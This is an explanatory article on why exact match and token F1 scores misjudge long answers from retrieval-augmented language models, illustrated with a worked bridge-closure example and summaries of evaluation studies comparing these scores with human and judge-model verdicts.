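# Why exact match and F1 fail on long answers from retrieval-augmented language models, and how to score such answers instead

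## How retrieval-augmented models answer, and how exact match and F1 score them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes its answer from them instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Because a test can include thousands of questions, researchers mostly score the answers with a program. Two of the most common scoring methods, exact match and token F1, compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, the one listed as correct in the dataset. Both methods were designed for answers of a few words, but researchers still use them now that RAG systems often write paragraphs.

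### Looking up, then writing

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) dates the method to 2020, when Meta AI combined a passage retriever with a text-generating model. The review attributes the method's spread to the limits of language models and search engines used alone. A language model invents facts, lacks information about events after its training and does badly on specialised subjects, while a search engine finds the right passages but cannot write text.

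A basic RAG system works in four steps. Ahead of time, the developer splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it and returns the best few. The program then puts the question and those passages into a single prompt, and the language model writes its answer from that prompt, often with a citation after each statement. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, write the last three steps as two formulas:

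C = R(q, D, k)

â = G(P(q, C))

Here q is the question, D the document collection, and C the k passages that the retriever R selects. P is the template that combines question and passages, G is the language model, and â is the answer.

Working systems add more steps. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that serves the staff of the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. Its index holds 130,663 records from sources such as logbooks, manuals, maintenance requests and chat messages. The system searches by meaning, by keyword and, optionally, through a graph of linked facts, and each search returns 100 candidates. It merges the lists, a second model re-ranks the top 50, and a language model writes an answer with citations that link to the original records. Other systems search more than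 once. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026), the model inspects the evidence after each search, identifies what is missing or contradictory, and searches again with an expanded question, for up to six rounds.

Search and writing can fail separately. Jiang and colleagues gave a model one retrieved passage at a time and tested it on two sets of questions that need facts from several documents. Even when the passage contained the right answer, the model answered wrongly in nearly half the cases. A good search score is therefore weak evidence that the answers are correct, so the answers need to be scored separately.

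### Short answers and long ones

Some questions have one right answer that is only a few words long. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, used such questions about fictional events. Their reference answers had a median length of two words and a maximum of ten. Researchers who use such questions usually make the system answer briefly too. Ross and colleagues told their models to give only the shortest correct answer, and *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) allows at most five words per answer on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions.

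A long-form answer runs from a sentence to several paragraphs, but its length matters less for scoring than how much valid answers can vary. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates close-ended questions, which have a definitive answer, from open-ended ones, which have several valid answers. Two good explanations of the same event may select different facts, put them in a different order and have few words in common. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that BLEU and ROUGE, two older scores based on shared word sequences, are of limited use for RAG answers because often no single correct text exists.

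Studies can score different kinds of answers on the same dataset. Choi and colleagues classify Natural Questions as close-ended, while Dong and colleagues classify it as long-form, along with ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer explanations. The same question can produce a phrase in one study and a paragraph in another, with both scored against the same reference of a few words.

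Take an invented case. A resident asks a city's RAG system: "Why is the Harbour Street bridge closed?" The retriever returns two documents.

- Source 1 is a council notice. It reports cracks in two steel girders.
- Source 2 is a repair schedule. It has the work ending in June.

The test set holds a short reference and a long one.

- Short reference: "cracked steel girders"
- Long reference: "Inspectors found cracks in two steel girders, so the council closed the bridge. Repairs are due to finish in June."

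Four systems answer.

- Answer A: "Cracked steel girders."
- Answer B: "The bridge was closed after inspectors found cracks in two of its steel girders. It should reopen in June."
- Answer C: "The bridge was closed although inspectors found no cracked steel girders. It should reopen in June."
- Answer D: "Inspectors found cracks in two steel girders, so the council closed the bridge. Repairs are due to finish in July."

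Answer A is correct but brief, and answer B is correct and complete. Answer C denies the actual cause of the closure. Answer D is the long reference with "June" changed to "July".

### What a reader wants from a long answer

The resident would want a correct answer, which C is not. The answer should also be complete. A names the cause but leaves out that inspectors found it and when the bridge will reopen, which someone who crosses the river every morning would probably like to know. The answer should be supported, meaning that each passage it cites backs the sentence that cites it. D would fail this test if it cited the repair schedule for July. The answer should be relevant. A paragraph on the engineer who designed the bridge might be true and carefully cited but still be no help. Finally, the answer should be readable, since even a correct answer is hard to use if the cause first appears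 in the ninth sentence.

An answer can have one of these qualities without another, even the two that look most alike. If the repair schedule is out of date and the work will run into August, B's "June" is fully supported by its source but false. Choi and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish support from truth. They count an answer as correct if it covers everything the question asks for and the retrieved passages back every statement in it. This removes the need for a reference answer, which helps with open-ended questions, but a system that faithfully repeats an outdated schedule passes their test.

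Their method splits the question into parts and the answer into individual statements, then computes three scores. Completeness is the share of the question's parts that the answer fully addresses. Conciseness is the share of the answer's statements that help to address one of those parts. Verifiableness is the share of statements that the retrieved passages support. They insist on reading completeness and conciseness together, because an answer tends to cover more parts simply by being longer. *SpectRAG* (2026) instead rates answers on how many sides of the question they cover, on the diversity of viewpoints, and on "empowerment", which is how much an answer helps a reader understand a topic and form a judgement. Neither scheme measures readability separately.

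### Exact match

Exact match (EM) gives an answer 1 if it equals the reference after a light clean-up of the text, and 0 otherwise. The clean-up is called normalisation, and both texts go through it. The official scoring script, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, does it in this order:

1. Put every letter in lower case.
2. Delete all punctuation marks.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
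4. Reduce any run of spaces to one.

Answer A, "Cracked steel girders.", becomes "cracked steel girders" after its capital and full stop are removed. This matches the short reference exactly, so A has an EM of 1. If the answer were "Because of cracked steel girders", EM would be 0, although no human marker would treat the two answers differently.

Normalisation removes only the most superficial differences. It does not reduce words to their stems, so "cracks" and "cracked" remain different words. It also does not match synonyms or different ways of writing a unit, such as "14.5 nC" and "14.5 nanocoulombs", an example from Sainju and colleagues.

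Deleting punctuation also has side effects. The script removes the mark without leaving a space, so "second-largest" becomes "secondlargest" and no longer matches "second largest". The effect on numbers is more serious. "14.5" and "1.45" both become "145", so an answer with a misplaced decimal point counts as an exact match. Some test designers therefore write a separate rule for numbers. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions on World Bank economic reports, accepts a number within 1% of the reference, so 78% passes when the reference is 78.2%.

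### Token F1

Token F1 gives partial credit. The script normalises both texts as before, splits them into words, and treats each text as a multiset, which ignores word order but keeps the number of times each word occurs. To find the overlap, it takes the smaller of the two counts for each word that occurs in both texts and adds these up.

Two fractions follow. Precision is the overlap divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the overlap divided by the length of the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Substitute the two fractions and most of the terms cancel, which leaves a simpler form:

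F1 = 2 × overlap / (answer length + reference length)

If the two texts have no word in common, the script returns 0.

Answer A and the reference are both 3 words long and share all 3 words, so F1 = 2 × 3 / (3 + 3) = 1. "Because of cracked steel girders" has 5 words and also shares 3 with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 3 / (5 + 3) = 0.75, although its exact match score is 0.

The counts in the bag matter when an answer repeats words. The answer "steel steel steel" has an overlap of only 1 with the short reference, because the reference contains "steel" once, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. If the script used a set of distinct words instead of a multiset, the same answer would be one word long and would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5. Authors sometimes write "set" even though the script uses a multiset.

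Answer B is the first one long enough to make the denominator interesting. After normalisation it reads:

*bridge was closed after inspectors found cracks in two of its steel girders it should reopen in june*

B has 18 words, counting "in" twice, and the reference still has 3. The denominator is therefore 21 for B and 6 for A, so B's score is lower.

When a dataset lists several references for a question, the script scores the answer against each one and keeps the highest score. If the bridge question listed both its references, A would share only "steel" and "girders" with the long one, for an F1 of 4 / 21 = 0.19, but it would keep its score of 1 from the short one. The script then averages the scores over all questions, weighting each question equally and counting unanswered ones as 0. Published figures such as "EM 33.5, F1 52.6" are these averages over a whole test set, multiplied by 100.

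### SQuAD, and the case for the two scores

The two scores in this form come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote questions about it, and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that answered each one. Systems also had to answer with a stretch of text from that paragraph, so an answer and its reference rarely worded the same fact differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues list as a benefit of this design that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. Most answers were short. About a fifth were dates or other numbers, and under 4% were whole clauses.

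"SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text" measured how well people did on its test. Every question had at least three human answers, so the second was scored against the others as if a system had produced it. These answers reached an EM of 77.0% and an F1 of 86.8%. The misses came mostly from inessential words that only one person included, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair has an EM of 0 and, because scoring ignores "the", an F1 of 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67. People who largely agreed with one another still lost 23 points on EM and 13 on F1.

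Other researchers soon applied the scores to answers that did not come from a given paragraph. *Quasar* (2017) used them for trivia questions with freely worded answers, but warned that they were "far from perfect", noting that human testers had lost marks for entering "0" where the reference had "zero". It also argued that a comparison between systems may be meaningful even if the absolute figures are not. That argument still holds, but only if the systems write in roughly the same way. If one answers in phrases and another in sentences, the scoring errors no longer affect both equally.

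The plainest argument for exact match and F1 is cost. The script that computes them is a short Python program that needs only the standard library and calls no model, so there is nothing to pay for. Anyone who runs it on the same file of answers also gets the same figure. The usual alternative, a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answer), is less reliably repeatable. The judge in *Retriever-Free Retrieval* ran partly on the researchers' own machines and partly through a commercial service. On 200 prompts that went through both, the verdicts agreed in 96.5% of cases, which is high but short of the complete agreement that string comparison would have given.

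Another argument for exact match and F1 is that they don't depend on a model's judgement. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, lists them with ROUGE as measures of this kind. It adds a judge model for cases where surface overlap misses a good answer, but cautions that the scores inherit the judge's limitations.

Ross and colleagues scored 171,228 short answers with both EM and a judge model. The judge did not mark a single exact match as incorrect, and it accepted a further 32.0% of the answers without one. They conclude that EM is a strict lower bound on correctness, meaning that it misses many right answers but accepts no wrong ones. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the judge was told to accept any answer that contained the reference and could hardly reject one that was identical to it. The conclusion is still reasonable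 for short facts, since an answer that matches the reference word for word is right except in rare cases, such as a misplaced decimal point.

*AfriEconQA* makes a fourth argument, that a small error in a number or a year changes the meaning of an answer about economic data. The benchmark therefore bases its main claims on EM and F1 and uses a judge model only as a secondary check. This is a good reason to use exact match on short answers, but a weaker reason to use F1 on longer ones, where a wrong figure is one word among many and may barely lower the score, as the single wrong month in answer D suggests.

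### Still in use, under shifting names

Ten years after SQuAD, RAG papers still routinely report both scores. *ShiftRAG* (November 2026) reports an EM of 0.335 and an F1 of 0.526 on Natural Questions, against 0.322 and 0.521 for its nearest rival. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) defines both scores much as the official script does, and adds a judge model's estimate of how many of the answer's claims the retrieved text supports. Dong and colleagues drop EM for long answers because they consider it too restrictive, but they keep token F1 and report 0.511 on ASQA.

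*AdaptR1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results as EM and F1 on six question sets, and also uses F1 as a training reward. Repeatable scores like these can still be imprecise. Averaged over the six sets, the paper's best system has an EM of 51.43, and the system it builds on has 50.65. Each set contributes 128 test questions, so the difference is six answers out of 768.

A model that writes whole sentences will almost never produce an answer identical to a three-word reference, so many researchers use a looser test, containment match, which checks whether the reference appears as a string anywhere in the answer. "Because of cracked steel girders" fails exact match but passes containment. Some papers give the looser test its own name, while others call it exact match (EM), so their figures can be hard to compare. Jiang and colleagues, following earlier work, call it "non-strict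 EM" in their text and plain EM in their results tables. Sainju and colleagues also report containment as EM, because the strict score would almost always be zero for paragraph-long answers, and they match against short references that a language model extracted from the long references. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) instead extracts a short answer from the model's free-form response and applies the strict test to that.

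| Work | What it calls "exact match" | What it calls "accuracy" |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The answer contains the reference | Not reported |
| Dong and colleagues | The whole answer equals the reference | The answer contains the reference |
| *HVM-GraphRAG* | The extracted answer equals the reference | The answer contains the reference |
| Sainju and colleagues | The answer contains the reference or a listed variant | A judge model finds the right answer in the response |

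A paper's scores sometimes show which definition of EM it uses. Under the strict definition, average EM can never be higher than average F1. Two identical texts share all their words, so every question with an EM of 1 also has an F1 of 1. An EM above the F1 beside it therefore means that the paper uses a looser test. For example, Jiang and colleagues report that Self-RAG, a system that decides for itself when to search, has an EM of 61.65 and an F1 of 35.21 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They explain that longer responses are more likely to include the reference answer somewhere, which raises their version of EM, while the extra words lower F1.

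The check can reveal nonstandard definitions but can't rule them out. Sainju and colleagues report an EM of 32.7% and an F1 of 70.3%. EM is lower than F1, as expected under the standard definitions, but their EM is a containment match and their F1 covers only the best-matching stretch of each response. They give both definitions only in the supplement, so a reader who skips it can't tell that the metrics are nonstandard.

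## Where exact match and F1 go wrong on long answers

EM and token F1 can mislead on long answers even when a paper defines them clearly. They have five weaknesses that do little harm in answers of a few words but a lot in paragraphs. The four answers to the bridge question show most of these weaknesses.

| Answer | EM, short reference | Containment, short reference | F1, short reference | F1, long reference |
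|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, brief) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B (correct, complete) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| C (denies the cause) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| D (wrong month) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.94 |

B is the answer the resident needs, but it doesn't rank first in any column. C is false, yet it scores higher than B on containment match and on F1 against the short reference. Against the long reference, B scores higher than C, but D, which gives the wrong month, scores far higher than both.

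### Long answers score low even when they are right

The overlap between two texts can't be larger than the number of words in the reference. If the reference has g words and the answer has n words, with n at least as large as g, the highest F1 the answer can get is

F1 = 2g / (n + g)

For a three-word reference, the highest possible F1 is 0.29 for an 18-word answer, 0.06 for 100 words and 0.015 for 400 words. An answer reaches the maximum for its length only if it contains every word of the reference. B has 18 words but scores 0.19, because it has "cracks" where the reference has "cracked". A wrong four-word answer, "Corroded steel cables snapped", shares one word with the reference and scores 2 × 1 / (4 + 3) = 0.29, about five times the maximum for a correct 100-word answer.

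Long answers tend to get low F1 scores because precision counts every answer word that is not in the reference as an error. That made sense for SQuAD's short extracts, but the additional words in a long answer are usually the explanation the reader asked for.

The effect is large in practice. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) kept the model fixed (GPT-4o-mini, reading whole conversations) and changed only the answering prompt. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, the model's average F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with one that asked for terse answers. The paper attributes the whole 34-point difference to wordiness. By comparison, ShiftRAG's lead over its nearest rival on Natural Questions was half a point.

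A faulty prompt can have the same effect by accident. In one test run in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), a LLaMA model wrote answers of about 45 words to questions with two-word references. Containment match accepted 81% of the answers, and token F1 accepted 5%. A 45-word answer with a two-word reference can score at most 0.085 on F1, well below the paper's two acceptance thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. After the researchers corrected the prompt, the median answer had seven words. Among answers that the model gave from memory, the share accepted by containment barely changed (5.9% before, 5.1% after), but the share accepted by F1 rose from 1.6% to 13.1%.

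Length can also reverse the result of an experiment. In tests by Ross and colleagues, answers grew longer as the researchers added documents to the prompt, despite the instruction to be brief. The judge model accepted 72.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with one document and 87.8% with five documents of different genres, but EM and F1 drifted downward as the number of documents rose. Someone with only those two scores would have concluded that the additional documents did harm. Token recall followed the judge closely, because it takes no account of answer length.

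Some researchers report F1 alongside EM to soften the penalty for extra words. *AB-RAG* (2026) lists correct answers that EM marked wrong because they contained more than the reference, and it calls F1 the fairer way to compare models. F1 does give such answers partial credit, but the extra words still cap their score, so a wordy model will still score below a terse one that gets no more answers right.

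### A correct paraphrase can score zero

"Fractures in the metal beams" is a fair answer to the bridge question, but it scores 0 on EM, containment and F1 because it shares no word with "cracked steel girders". A paraphrase of a long reference rarely scores exactly 0 on F1, mostly because long texts share common words such as "in" and "was". For example, "in" accounts for two of the 11 words that B shares with the long reference.

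*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) classifies 493 answers that failed EM but that human judges accepted, according to why they failed. Of these, 50.3% meant the same as the reference but were worded differently. Some used another form of a name, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Others put the reference inside a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". The questions had short factual answers, which should suit EM best.

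Overlap is lower still for open-ended questions. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 11,515 recent questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, using a language model's summaries of the replies as references. The four models averaged between 9% and 20% on ROUGE-1 F1, which is nearly the same calculation as token F1.

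Krishnappa and colleagues have only thin evidence for their claim that the answers kept the meaning of the references. They compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and all four models scored above 99% similarity. But the four averages lie within half a point of one another, so the measure hardly distinguishes the models. A separate model that checks whether one text follows from another classed 86% to 90% of the pairs as neutral. The study shows that answers to open questions share few words with a reference, but it can't show how many of those answers were good, because nobody judged them.

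### A wrong answer can score almost as high as a right one

Answer C contains the false claim that inspectors found *no* cracked girders. Correcting it ("The bridge was closed because inspectors found cracked steel girders. It should reopen in June.") raises its F1 against the short reference only from 0.33 to 0.35. Containment match does worse, giving both versions a score of 1 because both contain the string "cracked steel girders".

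Replacing one word of an answer changes the overlap by at most 1, so it changes F1 by at most 2 / (n + g). When the answer and reference both have 100 words, a one-word error in a date or amount lowers F1 by at most 0.01. Rewording can lower it by the same amount for every word changed. B uses seven words that the long reference lacks (*was, after, of, its, it, should, reopen*), and none of them makes it less accurate. B loses 0.39, while D, which would send the resident to a closed bridge in June or July, loses 0.06.

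Setting a threshold on F1 doesn't help. *CUE-R* (2026), which studies how retrieved evidence affects an answer, accepts an answer if it passes any of four tests, one of which is a token F1 above 0.8. D passes that test against the long reference and B fails it. Against a three-word reference, no answer longer than four words can pass it.

In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026) tested how well scores such as token F1 separate rewrites that keep an answer's meaning from rewrites that change it. They had a small language model rewrite reference answers in eight ways, such as putting them in the passive, swapping synonyms or changing numbers, and kept 500 of the results after checking them by hand. They measured each score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a meaning-preserving rewrite above a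 meaning-changing one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On the rewrites that concerned numbers, token F1 had an AUC of 0.111, which means it nearly always gave the meaning-changing rewrite the higher score.

The exact figure may be imprecise, because the results for several scores on this test are ninths (0.111, 0.222), which suggests that they come from few examples. The direction still follows from the formula, since changing "100" to "101" replaces one word, while an accurate paraphrase replaces many.

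### One reference cannot list every good answer

Some questions have more correct answers than a dataset can record. Kamalloo and colleagues cite the question "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?", for which the dataset did not list the United States Postal Service, a correct answer. Questions that ask for a list or have several acceptable answers made up 20.6% of their 493 cases. Another 15.0% were answers at a different level of detail, such as "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the date when the fiftieth star joined the American flag. About 14% came from ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers.

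The usual remedy, keeping the highest score over several references, is still standard in 2026 papers such as *SpectRAG*. It works when the references reword the same answer, but when each reference covers a different part of a full answer, an answer that combines the parts scores lower than one that matches a single reference.

Suppose the bridge question had two references, "cracked steel girders" and "failed inspection". An answer that gives either one alone scores 1. "Cracked steel girders and failed inspection" scores 0.67 against the first and 0.5 against the second, so its final score is 0.67. More generally, if an answer joins m references of equal length that share no words, and adds no words of its own, its best score is 2 / (m + 1). The score therefore falls as the answer becomes more complete, from 0.67 for two references to 0.5 for three and 0.18 for ten.

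When the answer to a question is a list, it is better to compare items than words. *ListQA* (2026) computes precision, recall and F1 over the elements of a list, using a judge model to decide whether each element is correct. The judge model's verdicts matched human verdicts on 92.8% of 3,313 elements from answers by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5, and its F1 for each answer had a correlation of 0.965 with the F1 based on human verdicts. A threshold on ROUGE matched human verdicts less often. F1 can therefore still be useful for long answers if it is computed over facts and they are matched by something better than spelling.

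### The sources play no part in the score

EM and F1 compare the answer only with the reference, not with the retrieved passages. A model that guesses "Cracked steel girders" without reading the council notice therefore scores 1, the same as a model that read it. The two cases look identical in a results table, although only the second shows that the RAG system works.

When a test uses real facts, models can often answer correctly without the documents because they may have learned the facts in training. According to Ross and colleagues, the model in *CUE-R* answered about 20% of its questions correctly with no documents. Ross and colleagues chose fictional events to prevent this, and their models got only 2% to 4% right without documents. When *CUE-R* duplicated a retrieved item in the prompt, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but the answers drew on the documents differently.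 An answer score alone would have missed that change, so *CUE-R* reports a grounding score alongside answer F1.

Citations can lower a score. The SQuAD script deletes punctuation, so "Cracked steel girders [1]." becomes "cracked steel girders 1". EM falls from 1 to 0 and F1 from 1 to 0.86. If there is no space before the bracket, the last word becomes "girders1", which no longer matches "girders", and F1 falls to 0.67. Stripping the citation marks before running the script avoids this.

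### What human judges found in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of EM and F1 with human judgments. The models they tested are now obsolete, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the study as a reason to distrust word-overlap metrics.

They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the test set of NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without accompanying text, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten of the systems answered from passages they retrieved from Wikipedia. The other two used OpenAI's InstructGPT without retrieval, one given only the question (zero-shot) and the other also given 64 worked examples (few-shot).

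The 12 systems produced 1,490 different pairs of question and answer. Two of the authors, who could use a search engine, marked each pair as correct or incorrect without knowing which system wrote the answer or whether it was the dataset's reference. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled those. The researchers then added every answer marked correct to the references and recomputed accuracy.

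Every system's score rose, by 24 points on average, but the two InstructGPT versions gained far more than the rest. The table shows them alongside the retrieval systems with the highest and lowest EM.

| System | EM | F1 | Judge model | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
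| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Zero-shot InstructGPT had the lowest EM score of the 12 systems by more than 20 points, but human judges rated it level with the good ones and rated the few-shot version best. To compare whole rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two methods rank the systems in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and -1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Tau with the human ranking was 0.23 for EM, 0.37 for F1, and 0.75 for a judge model (InstructGPT again, which saw the question, the reference and the answer).

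The judge model also misjudged some long answers. It ranked zero-shot InstructGPT above the few-shot version, while people ranked them the other way round. Kamalloo and colleagues checked the 86 zero-shot answers that people had marked wrong and found 47 that were unattributable, meaning they contained claims no source backed up. The judge model had accepted 30 of those. GPT-4, used as the judge in the same way, accepted only 9, so part of the problem was a weak judge.

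The human figures are limited too, because for long answers the annotators looked only at the part that answered the question. The 71.4% is the share of answers that contained the right fact, whether or not the rest of the paragraph was true.

A second experiment tested seven of the systems on CuratedTREC, 444 questions from a 2002 competition whose references are search patterns that allow for variant spellings. Pattern matching scored the systems 9.9 points lower than human judges did on average, so it was too strict, though less so than EM on NQ-Open. It ranked the systems in the same order as the judges, except for the two InstructGPT versions. Because pattern matching was too strict, a system built for the 2002 competition beat every modern one, whereas the judges put InstructGPT 2 to 3 points ahead of it.

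### Whether the scores still rank similar systems correctly

*Quasar* argues that EM and F1 may still rank systems correctly despite these problems, at least when the systems write in the same way.

Ten of the 12 systems that Kamalloo and colleagues compared gave short answers, and the other two were versions of InstructGPT, which tended to write sentences. Without InstructGPT, Kendall's tau rises from 0.23 to about 0.65 for EM and from 0.37 to a little over 0.8 for F1. The judge model gets about 0.92 on the same ten systems. F1 puts three of the 45 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and EM puts seven. So F1 ranks the short-answer systems largely correctly, and the very low published taus come from including InstructGPT in the comparison.

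Two newer studies support the same conclusion. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured how much worse RAG systems do when a question arrives in pieces over several turns instead of all at once. The average loss was 4.1 points by token F1 and 3.8 points by a judge model. Across set-ups, the two losses correlated at 0.94 or 0.96, depending on how the system formed its search query. The judge graded a candidate answer extracted from each response, which probably kept differences in length from affecting the comparison.

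*CUS-QA* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements on its open-ended questions about local knowledge. For text questions, systems' average scores on BLEU, ROUGE-L and another string-overlap measure correlated above 0.85 with human judgement. The paper suggests this is probably because many answers consist of names, for which an exact match is meaningful. Correlations were considerably lower for questions about images. The paper did not test EM or token F1.

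Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found more mixed evidence in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They collected five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, judged them by hand, and published them as the EVOUNA dataset. For string matching, they scored the one older system, DPR+FiD, with strict EM and the four chatbots and language models with containment match, because those four gave answers too long for EM.

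| Dataset and score | DPR+FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, human judges | 68.9 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 79.9 |
| Natural Questions, string match | 59.2 | 50.7 | 57.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 |
| TriviaQA, human judges | 81.5 | 78.4 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| TriviaQA, string match | 73.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 81.6 |

String matching ranked the systems exactly as people did in the TriviaQA results of Wang, Cheng and colleagues, although they conclude that no automatic method did so. On Natural Questions it made one mistake, placing DPR+FiD above ChatGPT-3.5. That count is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives different human scores for Natural Questions, and by those scores string matching got three of the ten pairs wrong.

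EVOUNA also shows that replacing string matching with a model as judge can make scores agree less with human judgments. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 as the judge ranked Bing Chat last, while people ranked it first or second, depending on the table. The judge agreed with people on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers, against 82.3% for string matching. Those answers were long and full of additional information, even after the researchers had removed the citations. String matching rarely accepted a wrong answer on these questions, and when it did, the answer usually mentioned the reference in passing or denied it, as C does.

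Containment match also does fairly well in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026). They scored answers by Falcon3-10B to 3,600 questions from each of three datasets with five methods: containment match (which they call exact match), a GPT-4o judge, a model that tests whether the reference implies the answer, and two measures of similarity in meaning. Correlations between the methods ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. On all three datasets, containment grouped with the judge and the implication test, while the two similarity measures formed a separate group. But the references were short facts and the study didn't include token F1, so it doesn't show how well either EM or F1 works on paragraphs.

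The clearest evidence against the defence comes from similar systems. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models from four families the same step-by-step reasoning prompt and about 1,000 questions from each of four reading-comprehension datasets. Two of the researchers then judged 1,288 answers by hand. Averaged over the eight models, the correlation with these verdicts was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge model. To turn F1 scores into verdicts of right or wrong, the researchers used a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3, the most lenient cut-off they tried, raised F1's correlation only to 0.45.

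These correlations are for single answers, but F1 also ranked whole systems wrongly, even though errors on single answers can average out. On DROP, a dataset in which many answers are numbers, the smaller version of Qwen 2 had an F1 of 27.1 and the larger one 25.6. The judge model accepted 48.5% of the smaller model's answers and 78.3% of the larger one's, a gap of 30 points in the opposite direction. Across all eight models, Kendall's tau between F1 and the judge works out to 0.43 on DROP, probably because some models put more words around their answers than others did, even with the same prompt.

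"Systems of one kind" therefore has to mean systems whose answers are about equally long, and a shared prompt does not guarantee that. Answer length is easy to check. Ross and colleagues published it along with their scores, so they could tell that EM and F1 were falling because the answers had grown longer.

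## Comparing a long answer with a reference text: what repaired matching can and cannot do

Researchers who already have a reference answer for every question usually try to repair the comparison before replacing it. The repairs range from changing one line in the scoring script to using a judge model on every answer. Most remove the penalty for length, and the more elaborate ones also accept paraphrases. None can reliably determine whether the parts of an answer that go beyond the reference are true.

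### Searching inside the answer

The simplest repair is containment match, which checks whether the reference appears as a string anywhere in the answer. A correct 400-word answer then scores as well as a correct three-word one. Unless the script compares whole words, though, a reference of "Iran" matches an answer of "Tirana".

Under containment, adding words to a response can help it pass but can never make it fail. A response that lists five possible reasons for the bridge closure passes if one of them is "cracked steel girders". The test also still depends on exact wording, so C passes and B fails.

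Sainju and colleagues, who built the search system for the Advanced Photon Source, repair token F1 instead. For a reference of ℓ words, their script slides windows of ℓ − 2 to ℓ + 2 words along the answer, computes token F1 for each window and keeps the highest score. B's best window is "steel girders", which scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80, compared with 0.19 for the whole answer. C contains all three reference words in a row, so it scores 1.00, which is still higher than B's score.

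Keeping the best window also raises the scores of wrong answers. With a three-word reference, a single shared word forms its own window and scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50, so "The bridge is made of steel" would get half marks as an explanation of the closure. A test set full of wrong answers on the right topic could average close to 50 out of 100, so a window F1 of 60 or 70 is weaker evidence of correct answers than the same score on SQuAD.

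### Listing other wordings

Many datasets list aliases, which are other accepted wordings of the same answer, such as "USA" for "United States". The script treats each one as an extra reference. This takes no extra work at scoring time, but someone has to write the lists.

Sainju and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract a short answer (a value with its unit, a device name, a command) from each paragraph-long reference and to list equivalents, with and without units, in digits and in words, and with common abbreviations. Both "14.5 nC" and "14.5 nanocoulombs" then count as matches. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers the researchers scored, so the lists may suit its wording better than another model's.

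Aliases work for names and quantities, which have few forms, but an explanation can be worded in too many ways to list. A list for the bridge question could include "girder cracks", "fractured beams" and "damage to the girders", and B would still fail, because it states the cause in seven words with "in two of its" in the middle. Adding every answer that human judges accepted, as Kamalloo and colleagues did, corrects the scores of the systems that were judged, but the next system will word some answers in new ways.

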